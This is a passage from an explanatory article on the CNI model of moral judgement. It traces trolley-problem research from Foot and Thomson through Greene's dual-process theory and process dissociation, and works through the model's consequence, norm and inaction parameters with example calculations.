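# The CNI model of moral judgement: consequences, norms and inaction in trolley-style dilemmas

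## Trolley problems as a measure of moral judgement before 2013

The CNI model is a statistical model of how people answer moral dilemmas. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues published it in 2017. Researchers use it to estimate how much people's answers depend on the consequences of an action (C), how much they depend on moral norms (N), and how far people lean towards doing nothing regardless of either (I). The model describes patterns in people's answers but not the mental process behind them. Gawronski's group built it to correct flaws in how psychologists measured moral judgement with the trolley problem, a dilemma borrowed from philosophy in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several.

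### The switch and the footbridge

The trolley problem began as a side example in an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the English philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who cannot brake and can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a riot, and save five hostages, only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one workman, while most are appalled at the idea of the judge framing anyone.

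One existing explanation was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees but does not intend, even where intending the same harm would be wrong. The driver does not need the lone workman to die, and if the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall, the driver would not climb down and kill him. The judge's plan, however, requires a death. Foot preferred an explanation based on the kinds of duty involved. The driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one. He cannot keep both, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

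The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name and most of its later form. Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, traces the footbridge case to an article Thomson published in 1976. She treated the problem more fully in a 1985 article, also titled *The Trolley Problem*. In that article's switch dilemma, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by standing next to a switch can turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. In the footbridge dilemma, a bystander on a bridge over the track can stop the trolley only by shoving a very heavy man into its path. Thomson felt that the passer-by may throw the switch, but everyone she had asked about the footbridge case said it would be wrong to push the man.

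Thomson replaced the driver with a passer-by because a driver who does nothing kills the five people on the track, while a passer-by who does nothing only lets them die. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, the passer-by would have to leave the switch alone, and Thomson thought that was false. She tried to explain the difference between the switch and footbridge cases in terms of rights. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights even if he is unharmed, whereas turning a trolley onto another track infringes nobody's. She later changed her mind and concluded that the passer-by may not turn the trolley, so philosophers disagree even about the switch case, which was supposed to be the easy one.

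As a side effect of Thomson's change of characters, the person in both of her cases kills only by acting, whereas Foot's driver kills whichever way he chooses. This difference mattered little to the philosophical argument but a good deal to the psychology that followed.

### How an answer became a score

Psychologists were putting trolley cases to ordinary people by 1993, when Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen published an empirical study of moral intuitions. People still judge the switch and footbridge dilemmas differently, but without the unanimity that Thomson found. Nonami, Ohtomo and colleagues (2026), in *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, asked 1,135 Japanese adults whether sacrificing one person to save five was ethically right. In the switch dilemma, 50.7 per cent said it was, compared with 21.0 per cent in the footbridge dilemma.

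Researchers described such answers with two terms from moral philosophy. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that brings about the greatest total well-being. Deontological theories hold that rules, such as the rule against killing the innocent, limit what anyone may do in pursuit of good results. Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that approval of pulling the lever or pushing the man counts as "characteristically utilitarian" because it maximises well-being for the larger number, while disapproval counts as "characteristically deontological" because it conforms to a norm. The labels apply only to the answer, so someone who would push the man need not hold a utilitarian theory or have reasoned as a utilitarian would. Kahane and Everett, in a chapter that Lillehammer summarises, argue that some lay answers labelled "utilitarian" have only a tenuous relation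 to what philosophers mean by the word.

A typical experiment gave participants a set of trolley-type dilemmas, stories in which a harmful action would break a moral norm but produce the better overall outcome, and averaged each person's answers into one score. Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, used fourteen, including the footbridge, a lifeboat, a surgery and a crying baby. In 2008, Kahane and Shackel had asked philosophers to classify the dilemmas in an earlier, widely used set, and found that some did not reliably set utilitarian answers against deontological ones. Eleven of Bartels and Pizarro's fourteen were close variants of dilemmas in that set, and the philosophers' classifications supported using only seven of those eleven. Bartels and Pizarro's main results held when they kept only those seven. Some researchers asked participants for a moral judgement, whether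 the action is right or acceptable, while others asked for a moral decision, whether the participant would do it. Researchers labelled both kinds of answer utilitarian or deontological.

### Greene's dual-process theory

The psychologist Joshua Greene developed the theory that made these scores important. He and four colleagues published the first brain-imaging study of such dilemmas, *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001). Volunteers read the dilemmas while a scanner recorded their brain activity. According to an account from Harvard University (2007), cases like the footbridge dilemma were associated with increased activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion and social behaviour.

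Brain-imaging data are too noisy for a comparison of two single stories, so the team wrote one set of dilemmas resembling the footbridge case and another resembling the switch case. Greene (2009) recalls in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that they did not know which features made the difference, so they guessed. They called a dilemma "personal" if the action would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, other than by deflecting an existing threat, and "impersonal" otherwise. Greene expected the distinction to need replacing, and he insists that his dual-process theory does not depend on it.

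According to the theory, deliberate weighing of good and bad consequences produces utilitarian answers, while automatic emotional reactions to causing harm produce deontological ones. The thought of pushing a man off a bridge sets off a strong negative reaction, so people usually reject it even though one death would save five lives. The thought of throwing a switch sets off a weaker reaction or none, so people more often choose to save the five.

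Part of the original evidence was later overturned. The 2001 paper reported that people took longer to approve of personal harms than to condemn them, as expected if approval requires effort. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and traced the effect to a few stories in which the harm had no compelling benefit to justify it. People condemned those harms quickly, which lowered the average time for condemnation. Among stories with a real conflict, approving and condemning took equally long. Greene fully conceded the point and relied on later work instead. In a 2008 experiment, he and his colleagues had people answer high-conflict dilemmas under cognitive load, an extra demand on their mental resources. The load slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones. Other researchers had found that people with greater working memory capacity gave more utilitarian answers. Patients with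 damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which leaves them with emotional deficits, gave roughly five times as many utilitarian answers as a comparison group.

This evidence is respectable, but the result from patients with brain damage shows how much interpretation the score requires. On Greene's account, these patients accept the sacrifice because they lack a reaction against harming the one person. Nobody supposes that brain damage made them care more about the five. Either change would have raised the score, so researchers could test the two halves of the theory separately only once statistical models had split the score.

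### Caring about the five, or not minding about the one

Gawronski and Ng identify two confounds in this way of measuring, where the design ties together things that should vary separately. One is in the scale. Participants must choose between the better outcome and the norm against killing, so accepting one means rejecting the other. If someone accepts the sacrifice in nine of fourteen dilemmas, her utilitarian score is nine and her deontological score is five. The second score adds no information, because it is always fourteen minus the first. Any trait that correlates positively with one score must therefore correlate negatively, and equally strongly, with the other.

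Findings on psychopathy showed the problem clearly. Psychopathy is a personality style that combines low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking, and psychologists measure it by degrees in the general population as well as in prisons. Bartels and Pizarro gave their fourteen dilemmas and personality questionnaires to 208 undergraduates. Students who scored higher on psychopathy tended to prefer the utilitarian option more strongly (a correlation of 0.38). This preference also correlated with Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people (0.35), and with the belief that life is meaningless (0.21). All three associations remained after the researchers controlled for gender and for the wish to make a good impression.

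Bartels and Pizarro concluded that people can reach the same utilitarian answer in at least two ways. One person may accept the sacrifice after thinking it through, out of real concern for the welfare of others, while another accepts it because causing a death does not trouble him much. Bartels and Pizarro pointed out that their own method could not tell these two people apart. Their conclusion was more sensible than the one implied by some theorists at the time, who treated utilitarian answers as correct and deontological answers as errors of judgement. By that standard, the callous and manipulative students had the best moral judgement.

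The association between psychopathy and unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas is small. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined the available studies and found an average correlation of only 0.16. Several studies had found no association, including a 2010 study in which Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser compared psychopathic offenders with other offenders and with healthy people. Bartels and Pizarro suspected that offenders have reasons to answer as they think an average person would. Whatever the size of the correlation, researchers cannot tell from the score whether it reflects more concern for outcomes or less concern about doing harm. They needed models that estimate the two separately to make progress on that question.

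### Following a norm, or just not acting

The other confound is that in nearly all the stories, the utilitarian option is to act and the deontological option is to do nothing. Marshall and colleagues describe the switch and footbridge dilemmas as scored this way, with endorsing action counted as a utilitarian decision and avoiding action as a deontological one. A person who dislikes intervening, whatever the stakes, will therefore score as strongly deontological.

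There is good reason to think that some people have a general preference for inaction. Omission bias, the tendency to see harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by not acting, can produce such a preference. Foot set aside the distinction between omission and commission because it differs from the distinction between allowing and doing. An actor who fails to turn up, for example, spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. The psychologists' scoring did not account for this difference.

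Gawronski and Ng illustrate the problem by reversing the footbridge case. A man is about to fall off the bridge into the path of the trolley, and his body would stop it before it reached the five people on the track. The participant could grab his arm and save him, but then the five would die. In this version, doing nothing gives the better outcome but violates the norm. Someone who answers both versions can give four combinations of answers.

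| Push the man? | Catch the falling man? | What the two answers have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The larger number lives |
| No | Yes | The participant keeps to the norm |
| No | No | The participant does nothing |
| Yes | Yes | The participant acts |

The ordinary footbridge dilemma tests only a case in which a moral norm forbids the action that would save more lives. A person who follows the norm and a person who never intervenes both answer no, and both count as deontological. A yes may likewise come from someone who wants to save the most lives or from someone who is simply quick to act. This ambiguity also bears on the psychopathy question, since psychopathy is usually described as including poor impulse control. A general readiness to act would raise a person's utilitarian score even if they had no concern for the five and no special indifference to the one.

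A more familiar complaint about trolley research is that the stories are absurd. Foot herself remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, and participants have to accept much stranger certainties, such as the power of one body to stop a trolley. The complaint is fair, but researchers can address it by writing more realistic stories. Gawronski and Ng give the case of Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014. Flying him home offered his best chance of survival but risked starting an outbreak that might kill many more. He was flown home and recovered. As with the man falling from the bridge, the duty to save a life required action, while caution on behalf of the larger number required leaving him where he was. But even entirely believable stories would have had the same two faults as the trolley if the greater good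 had always called for action.

Such studies produced a single number, the rate at which people chose the sacrifice. At least three tendencies can affect that rate: choosing whatever has the better consequences, following a moral norm, and preferring inaction or action regardless of either. The rate alone cannot show how much each tendency contributes. Someone who refuses to push the man may give little weight to the five lives, hold to the rule against killing, or prefer not to act at all. The process dissociation model of 2013 was the first statistical attempt to address this problem, and the CNI model followed four years later.

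## The first statistical separation: process dissociation in 2013

In 2013 the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski replaced the single utilitarian score with two scores that can vary separately. They adapted a method called process dissociation (PD), which psychologists had developed to separate conscious from unconscious uses of memory, according to Payne's *What Mistakes Disclose* (2008).

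Larry Jacoby introduced process dissociation in 1991. A person may say she has seen a word before because she remembers seeing it or because it merely feels familiar. In one test, both influences favour answering yes. Jacoby added a second test in which participants had to say no to words from a particular earlier list. Someone who remembered where the word came from would say no, while a feeling of familiarity would still favour yes. Jacoby compared the two tests to estimate how much each influence contributed. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) made the same kind of comparison with moral dilemmas.

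### Two versions of each story

Conway and Gawronski used ten stories, each in two versions, and asked whether the harmful action was appropriate. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* (Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni, 2017) describes several of them. In one, townspeople are hiding from soldiers who will murder them if a baby cries, and the only way to keep the baby quiet is to smother it. This is an incongruent dilemma, because consequences and norms favour different options. Killing the baby saves more lives but breaks the norm against killing.

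In the other version, the soldiers will put the townspeople to hard labour instead of murdering them. Smothering the baby is the same act as before, but the benefit is now far too small to justify it. This makes the dilemma congruent, meaning that consequences and norms both favour leaving the baby alone. In other pairs, torture prevents either a deadly bomb or a messy but harmless paint bomb, and painful animal research leads either to a cure for AIDS or to a better facial cleanser.

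A congruent version can also increase the harm the act causes. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) quotes a story in which a driver can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old lady. In the congruent version, a group of children replaces the old lady.

Process dissociation (PD) needs stories without a real conflict, which earlier researchers had mostly regarded as uninformative. Two people may both agree to smother a baby to save a town, but if only one of them would also do it to spare the town some hard labour, their first answers probably did not mean the same thing.

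### From two rejection rates to two parameters

The PD model divides answers into three patterns. The parameter U is the probability that an answer follows the consequences, and D is the probability that it follows the norm against harm, given that it does not follow the consequences.

| Pattern | Probability | Congruent dilemma | Incongruent dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the consequences | U | Reject harm | Accept harm |
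| Follows the norm against harm | (1 − U) × D | Reject harm | Reject harm |
| Follows neither | (1 − U) × (1 − D) | Accept harm | Accept harm |

Adding up the patterns in which people reject harm gives one equation for each kind of dilemma:

Rejection rate in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

Rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

The second expression also appears in the first, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves U alone. Dividing the second equation by (1 − U) then gives D:

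U = congruent rejection rate − incongruent rejection rate

D = incongruent rejection rate ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose a group of participants rejects harm in 86 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 56 per cent of incongruent ones. Its U is 0.86 − 0.56 = 0.30, and its D is 0.56 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.80. A second group also rejects harm in 56 per cent of incongruent dilemmas, but in only 61 per cent of congruent ones, so its U is 0.05 and its D is about 0.59. The two groups are identical on the traditional measure, since each accepts harm in 44 per cent of incongruent dilemmas. Under PD, the second group's lower U means that it responds less to consequences, and its lower D means that it rejects harm less consistently.

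The subtraction works only if U and D have the same values in both kinds of dilemma, an assumption known as invariance. The model also puts U first, so an answer counts towards D only if it does not follow the consequences. This order is a rule for dividing up the answers and does not imply which consideration comes to mind first.

### What Conway and Gawronski found

In their first study, Conway and Gawronski compared the two parameters with personality traits. People with higher D scores tended to have more empathic concern, take other people's perspectives more readily and be more religious. U was related to need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking), though *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition* (Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo, 2020) describes this correlation as only a trend.

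Both parameters rose with moral identity, the importance people attach to being a moral person. The traditional score did not show this association. Someone who cares a great deal about morality may be both unusually reluctant to harm the one person and unusually concerned about the five, and these two tendencies cancel out on a single scale.

The second study tested cognitive load by having some of its 56 students memorise a string of characters while judging the dilemmas. This reduced U but left D unchanged. In the third study, participants who saw photographs of the victims had higher D scores than those who did not, while U stayed the same. Conway and Gawronski presented this as an effect of empathy. Conway's doctoral thesis, *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, describes the same manipulation as making the harm more vivid, which is closer to what the participants experienced.

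The two experiments fitted Greene's dual-process theory very well because a demand on deliberate thought changed one parameter and an emotional prompt changed the other. The load result now looks doubtful. It came from a sample of 56, which was a weak basis for such an important finding. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined twelve studies suited to PD analysis, with 2,577 participants in total, and found no significant overall effect of load, time pressure and similar manipulations.

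Other results fit the theory poorly. In *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, Gawronski, Ng and Dale cite research in which time pressure reduced D among religious participants but did not change U, the reverse of what the theory predicts. They also cite a study in which people who did better on tests of cognitive reflection scored higher on both parameters.

Ludwig and colleagues applied PD to the features that distinguish the footbridge dilemma from the switch dilemma. In three experiments they varied whether the harm was a means to the rescue or a side effect, and in two of them they also varied whether the person acting inflicted it directly. They asked for moral decisions, whereas Conway and Gawronski had asked for judgements. They predicted from the dual-process theory that using someone as a means would affect only D, but both features raised D and lowered U. The usual reluctance to push the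 man may therefore involve less attention to the five as well as more resistance to harming the one. A single acceptance rate could not have separated these two effects.

Some evidence links D to how people respond to the pain of others. Christov-Moore and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 adults while they watched videos of a needle piercing a hand. At least a month later, the same people answered the PD dilemmas. Those with a stronger response in part of the frontal cortex had higher D scores, but their U scores were no different. The long gap between the two sessions is a strength, but 19 people are too few to settle a question about individual differences.

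However, Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that D can also reflect explicit thought about moral principles, not just emotion. *Social class and moral judgment* uses plainer names, calling U a tendency to maximise outcomes and D a tendency to reject harm. These names describe people's answers without implying how they reached them.

### Gender, philosophers and antisocial traits

*Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) used PD to reanalyse 40 studies with 6,100 participants and examine why men give more utilitarian answers than women. Women scored higher on D by 0.57 standard deviations, while men scored higher on U by only 0.10. If scores follow a bell curve, the average woman has a higher D score than about 72 per cent of men, and the average man has a higher U score than about 54 per cent of women.

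Friesdorf and colleagues concluded that men and women differ in their emotional reactions to harm but hardly at all in how they evaluate outcomes. The claim about outcomes is well supported, but the data don't establish that the other difference is emotional. Women's higher D scores mean only that they reject harmful actions more consistently, whatever their reason.

PD was also relevant to the dispute over psychopathy. Kahane and colleagues argued in 2015 that willingness to sacrifice someone reflects antisocial traits more than genuine utilitarianism. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) replied with seven studies in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. The first two examined philosophers, including 273 with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Those who identified as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, endorsed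 sacrifices more often than deontologists or virtue ethicists. So people with utilitarian views do at least tend to give the answers that psychologists call utilitarian.

The other five studies applied PD to people without philosophical training. On the traditional score, Conway and colleagues reproduced many of the associations with antisocial traits that Kahane's group had reported. The PD analysis showed that these associations reflected lower D, with no increase in U. Conway's thesis reports the same pattern for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and the belief that life is meaningless, the three traits that Bartels and Pizarro had linked to utilitarian answers. Conway later wrote in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that antisocial traits also predict somewhat lower U. These results suggest that Bartels and Pizarro's callous students were less concerned about harming one person,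 but no more concerned than others about saving five.

U is better understood as a tendency to accept harm when it produces the better outcome and to reject it when it does not, which is narrower than utilitarianism in the philosopher's sense. Kahane replied in the same symposium that utilitarians also expect people to make large sacrifices for distant strangers, and that a willingness to push someone off a bridge reveals little about this commitment. Kunnari and colleagues note that U does not correlate positively with belief in a duty to maximise the good.

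### How reliable the scores are for one person

Kunnari and colleagues tested PD as a measure of individual differences, using two simulations and the answers of 1,010 participants. They found that both parameters had poor reliability. One reason may be that the dilemmas vary so much. PD gives the same weight to killing the young Hitler to prevent the Second World War as to swerving into the old lady, though the benefits are hardly comparable.

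Kunnari and colleagues found that randomly generated answers produced correlations of U and D with the traditional score, which Conway and Gawronski had treated as evidence that the score mixed two tendencies. Such correlations are expected because the traditional score is the rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas, and that rate appears in the formulas for both parameters.

The formula for D also includes U. With ten dilemmas of each kind, a person with a U of 0.8 can have rejected harm in at most two incongruent dilemmas, so D can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A single changed answer can move D from 0 or 1 to 0.5. Across the 40 studies that Friesdorf and colleagues analysed, the average correlation between U and D was only 0.10. Conway and Gawronski had taken a weak correlation as a sign that the two tendencies are separate, but Kunnari and colleagues object that two scores can be uncorrelated and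 still depend on each other through their formulas.

This criticism applies mainly to individual scores, such as those used in the personality correlations. Kunnari and colleagues accept that errors can cancel out when researchers average over many people, so the gender comparison is less affected.

### Refusing harm, or refusing to act

PD and the traditional score share a more basic fault, which would remain even if the scores were perfectly reliable. In every PD dilemma, a norm forbids the proposed action. Gawronski and colleagues explain that norms therefore always favour inaction, and that in congruent dilemmas consequences favour it too. Someone who never intervenes will reject the action in all twenty cases. Her U will be 0 and her D will be 1, the highest possible score for following the norm against harm, even if she has given no thought to any norm.

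The same problem affects less extreme cases. The first group in the worked example has a U of 0.30 and a D of 0.80. Its members might follow consequences 30 per cent of the time and otherwise follow the norm against harm in four cases out of five. Or they might have no regard for the norm and, whenever consequences do not decide their answer, choose inaction four times out of five because they are reluctant to get involved. Both explanations give rejection rates of 0.86 and 0.56. D therefore combines sensitivity to norms with a general preference for inaction, and the CNI model later supplied an exact formula for this mixture. U does not have this problem, because the reluctance adds equally to both rejection rates and disappears when one is subtracted from the other.

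Women's higher D scores could reflect a stronger commitment to the norm against harm or a greater reluctance to act. Researchers later used the CNI model to examine this question. The low D scores of people with antisocial traits are ambiguous in the same way.

More dilemmas of the same kind would not help. *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making* used a set of dilemmas that also included actions required by a norm, but calculated U and D only from the dilemmas about forbidden actions. The PD equations cannot represent a case in which the norm requires action, such as that of the man falling from the bridge.

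## The CNI model of 2017: four versions of each dilemma and three parameters

Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, added the missing cases, in which a norm requires the action. They argued that trolley studies could not show whether an answer was utilitarian or deontological, because the studies varied neither the consequences nor the norm. Suppose a man would turn the trolley onto the lone workman even if the main track were empty. Saving five lives cannot explain his answer, so it makes little sense to call it utilitarian. Similarly, a woman's refusal to act does not show respect for a norm if she would also refuse when a norm required the action. To learn what an answer depends on, researchers have to change the consequences and the norm separately and see whether the answer changes.

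### Four versions of one story

The CNI model therefore needs four versions of every story. In each version, a moral norm either forbids the action (a proscriptive norm) or requires it (a prescriptive norm), and the action's benefits for everyone's well-being are either greater or smaller than its harms.

One of the stories, the immune-deficiency dilemma, is based on the case of Kent Brantly. The participant is the director of a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student volunteer with a chronic immune deficiency has caught a rare and highly contagious virus. Gawronski and Ng print all four versions, which can be summarised as the following questions.

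| | Benefits of acting greater than costs | Benefits of acting smaller than costs |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | The virus kills old people and children. A drug would stop it from spreading, but the side effects would kill the student. Would you give her the drug? | The virus causes severe stomach cramps. The same drug would stop it from spreading and kill the student. Would you give her the drug? |
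| Norm requires acting | The virus causes severe stomach cramps in others, but the student will die unless she goes home for treatment. Moving her may spread the virus. Would you take her out of quarantine? | The virus kills old people and children, and the student will die unless she goes home for treatment. Moving her may spread the virus. Would you take her out of quarantine? |

In the two versions in the top row, the student dies if the director acts, and in the two in the bottom row, she dies if the director does nothing. Gawronski and Ng explain that every story pairs an action with an inaction that has the same immediate effect. Killing the student breaks a norm against killing, and leaving her to die breaks a norm that requires saving a life.

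A deadly virus is a reason to give the drug in one row, but a reason not to send the student home from quarantine in the other. Participants therefore cannot appear sensitive to consequences just by acting whenever the stakes are high. The dilemmas with a deadly virus are incongruent because the norm and the consequences conflict. Those with stomach cramps are congruent because both count against giving the drug and in favour of sending the student home.

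The rows do not match perfectly. The drug is certain to kill the student and is effective against the virus, whereas moving her carries only "a considerable risk" of spreading it. Someone who discounts risks will see less difference between the two quarantine versions than between the two drug versions, though the model treats the differences as equivalent.

The original set contains six stories, or 24 dilemmas, and each story is based on real events. The assisted-suicide dilemma draws on the death of Brittany Maynard, an American with brain cancer, and the abduction dilemma draws on the murder of the journalist James Foley by ISIS. The others concern organ transplants, the torture of a suspect to find an abducted child, and the use of unapproved vaccines in an epidemic. A later set has twelve stories and 48 dilemmas.

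The footbridge case can illustrate the same design, although it is not one of the six stories. In each version below, the fall will kill the man and his body will stop the trolley.

| | Benefits of acting greater than costs | Benefits of acting smaller than costs |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | Push the man to save five lives? | Push the man to spare five people minor injuries? |
| Norm requires acting | Catch the falling man, if five people will then suffer minor injuries? | Catch the falling man, if five people will then die? |

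Traditional trolley research used almost only the type of question in the top left cell. Process dissociation added the top right cell, and the CNI model added the bottom row.

### Three forks and four patterns

To turn the answers into parameters, Gawronski and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree. This is a statistical model that explains how often people give each answer by dividing the answers among branches, each with its own probability. The CNI tree has three forks:

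- With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. The person acts if the benefits are greater than the costs and otherwise does nothing.
- If the answer does not follow the consequences, it follows the norm with probability N. The person acts if the norm requires it and does nothing if the norm forbids it.
- If neither consequences nor norms decide the answer, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I.

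In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer compare the last fork to the throw of a loaded die. The throw is fair when I is 0.5, while values above 0.5 favour inaction and values below it favour action.

The three forks produce four branches, each corresponding to a pattern of answers across the four types of dilemma. The rates at which people choose to act in each type are labelled p1 to p4.

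| Branch | Probability | Forbidden, benefits greater (p1) | Forbidden, benefits smaller (p2) | Required, benefits greater (p3) | Required, benefits smaller (p4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows consequences | C | Act | Do nothing | Act | Do nothing |
| Follows the norm | (1 − C) × N | Do nothing | Do nothing | Act | Act |
| Inaction regardless | (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
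| Action regardless | (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I) | Act | Act | Act | Act |

The equations come straight from this table. To find the rate of action in one type of dilemma, add the probabilities of all the branches that have "Act" in its column. The last branch appears in every sum, so it is convenient to call its probability r:

r = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

p1 = C + r

p2 = r

p3 = C + (1 − C) × N + r

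p4 = (1 − C) × N + r

In the footbridge illustration, p2 is the rate of pushing the man to spare five people minor injuries. Neither the consequences nor the norm favours pushing him, so only the "action regardless" branch leads to it. Both favour catching the man at the cost of minor injuries (p3), so three of the four branches lead to that response.

Like process dissociation, the model assumes invariance, meaning that C is the same in all four types of dilemma and N is the same for norms that forbid action and norms that require it. The tree also places consequences before norms by convention, an order that critics later challenged.

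### A worked example

If a group has C = 0.30, N = 0.50 and I = 0.60, then 30 of every 100 answers it gives to each type of dilemma follow the consequences. Half of the remaining 70, or 35, follow the norm. The other 35 depend on neither, and 60 per cent of them (21) are inaction and 40 per cent (14) are action.

In a trolley-type dilemma, the 30 answers that follow consequences and the 14 that favour action regardless all support acting, so p1 is 0.44. When the benefits are too small to justify a forbidden action, only the 14 support acting, so p2 is 0.14. When the norm requires the action and the benefits are greater than the costs, the 35 norm-following answers also support acting (30 + 35 + 14 = 79), so p3 is 0.79. When the norm requires the action but the costs are greater, only the norm-following answers and those that favour action regardless support acting (35 + 14 = 49), so p4 is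 0.49.

Researchers have to work in the other direction, from the observed rates to the parameters. Subtracting p2 from p1 removes r and leaves C:

C = p1 − p2 = 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30

The other pair of dilemmas gives the same result, since p3 − p4 = 0.79 − 0.49 = 0.30. To find N, hold the consequences fixed and compare a required action with a forbidden one:

(1 − C) × N = p4 − p2 = 0.49 − 0.14 = 0.35

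N = 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = 0.50

The comparison of p3 with p1 also gives 0.35. Finally, r is equal to p2, so dividing it by the share of answers that neither consequences nor norms decide gives the probability of action in that remainder:

1 − I = 0.14 ÷ (0.70 × 0.50) = 0.40

I = 0.60

N and I are easy to misread because they are conditional probabilities. N applies only to answers that do not follow the consequences, which make up 70 per cent of the total in this group, so an N of 0.50 means that 35 per cent of all answers follow the norm. I applies to the even smaller share that follows neither the consequences nor the norm, and its estimate depends on people going against both considerations in congruent dilemmas, which became another point of dispute. If a person always follows the consequences, C is 1, no answers are left over, and N and I cannot be determined.

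### Two people with the same trolley score

Suppose that the values in the example belong to one person, Anna, who has answered a great many dilemmas of each type. Another person, Ben, has C = 0, N = 0.20 and I = 0.45. For Ben, r is 1 × 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44. His rates of action look like this beside Anna's:

| | C | N | I | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
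| Ben | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a traditional study Anna and Ben would receive the same score, since each accepts the sacrifice in 44 per cent of trolley-type dilemmas. But Ben's answers do not depend on the consequences. He would be as willing to push a man off a bridge to spare five people some bruises as to save their lives. His utilitarian answers come from a weak response to norms and a slight preference for action. Anna responds to both consequences and norms, and when neither determines her answer, she leans towards inaction.

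Measuring p1 more precisely, even by asking a million people about the footbridge dilemma, would not distinguish them, because p1 gives only one equation for three unknowns. If p1 is 0.44, C could be anything from 0 to 0.44, depending on the values of N and I.

### What the older parameter D contained

The two types of dilemma in which a norm forbids the action are the incongruent and congruent dilemmas of process dissociation (PD). If the CNI equations describe the answers correctly, they therefore also determine what the PD parameters U and D measure. People reject the harmful action at a rate of 1 − p1 in the incongruent dilemmas and 1 − p2 in the congruent ones. Putting these rates into the PD formulas gives:

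U = (1 − p2) − (1 − p1) = p1 − p2 = C

D = (1 − p1) ÷ (1 − C) = 1 − (1 − N) × (1 − I) = N + (1 − N) × I

So U is the same quantity as C, while D is a mixture. It includes every answer that follows the norm, plus the share of the remaining answers that favour inaction regardless. Anna's D is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80, but many other combinations of N and I would give the same figure. Three groups that each have a C of 0.30 and a D of 0.80 show how much the older model could leave undetected:

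| N | I | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The three groups respond identically to forbidden actions, the only ones that PD covers. They differ greatly when a norm requires the action. The group with an N of 0.80 would catch the falling man in 70 per cent of cases even if five people died as a result, and the group with an N of 0 would do so in only 14 per cent. The person who never acts, and so has a D of 1, has an N of 0 and an I of 1 in the CNI model.

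Gawronski and Ng suggest that U can also be distorted, because PD does not control for general action tendencies. The equations do not support this, since r cancels out of the subtraction. Estimates of U and C can still differ in practice, because C is also estimated from the dilemmas in which a norm requires the action.

### Estimating the parameters from real answers

Real answers hardly ever satisfy the equations exactly. There are four observed rates but only three parameters, so usually no set of values reproduces all four. Researchers instead use maximum-likelihood estimation. For any trial values of C, N and I, the equations predict four rates of action. If people chose action in *a* out of *n* answers to one type of dilemma, and the predicted rate is *p*, the probability of those answers is proportional to:

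p^a × (1 − p)^(n − a)

Multiplying the four results gives the likelihood of the whole set of answers. A computer program searches for the values of C, N and I that maximize this likelihood.

Lu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction*, published enough detail to check the procedure by hand. They gave the 24 original dilemmas to 89 young people in China with high scores on a test of Internet addiction and to 38 with low scores. Converted from averages out of six, the rates of action and the published estimates were:

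| Internet addiction score | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
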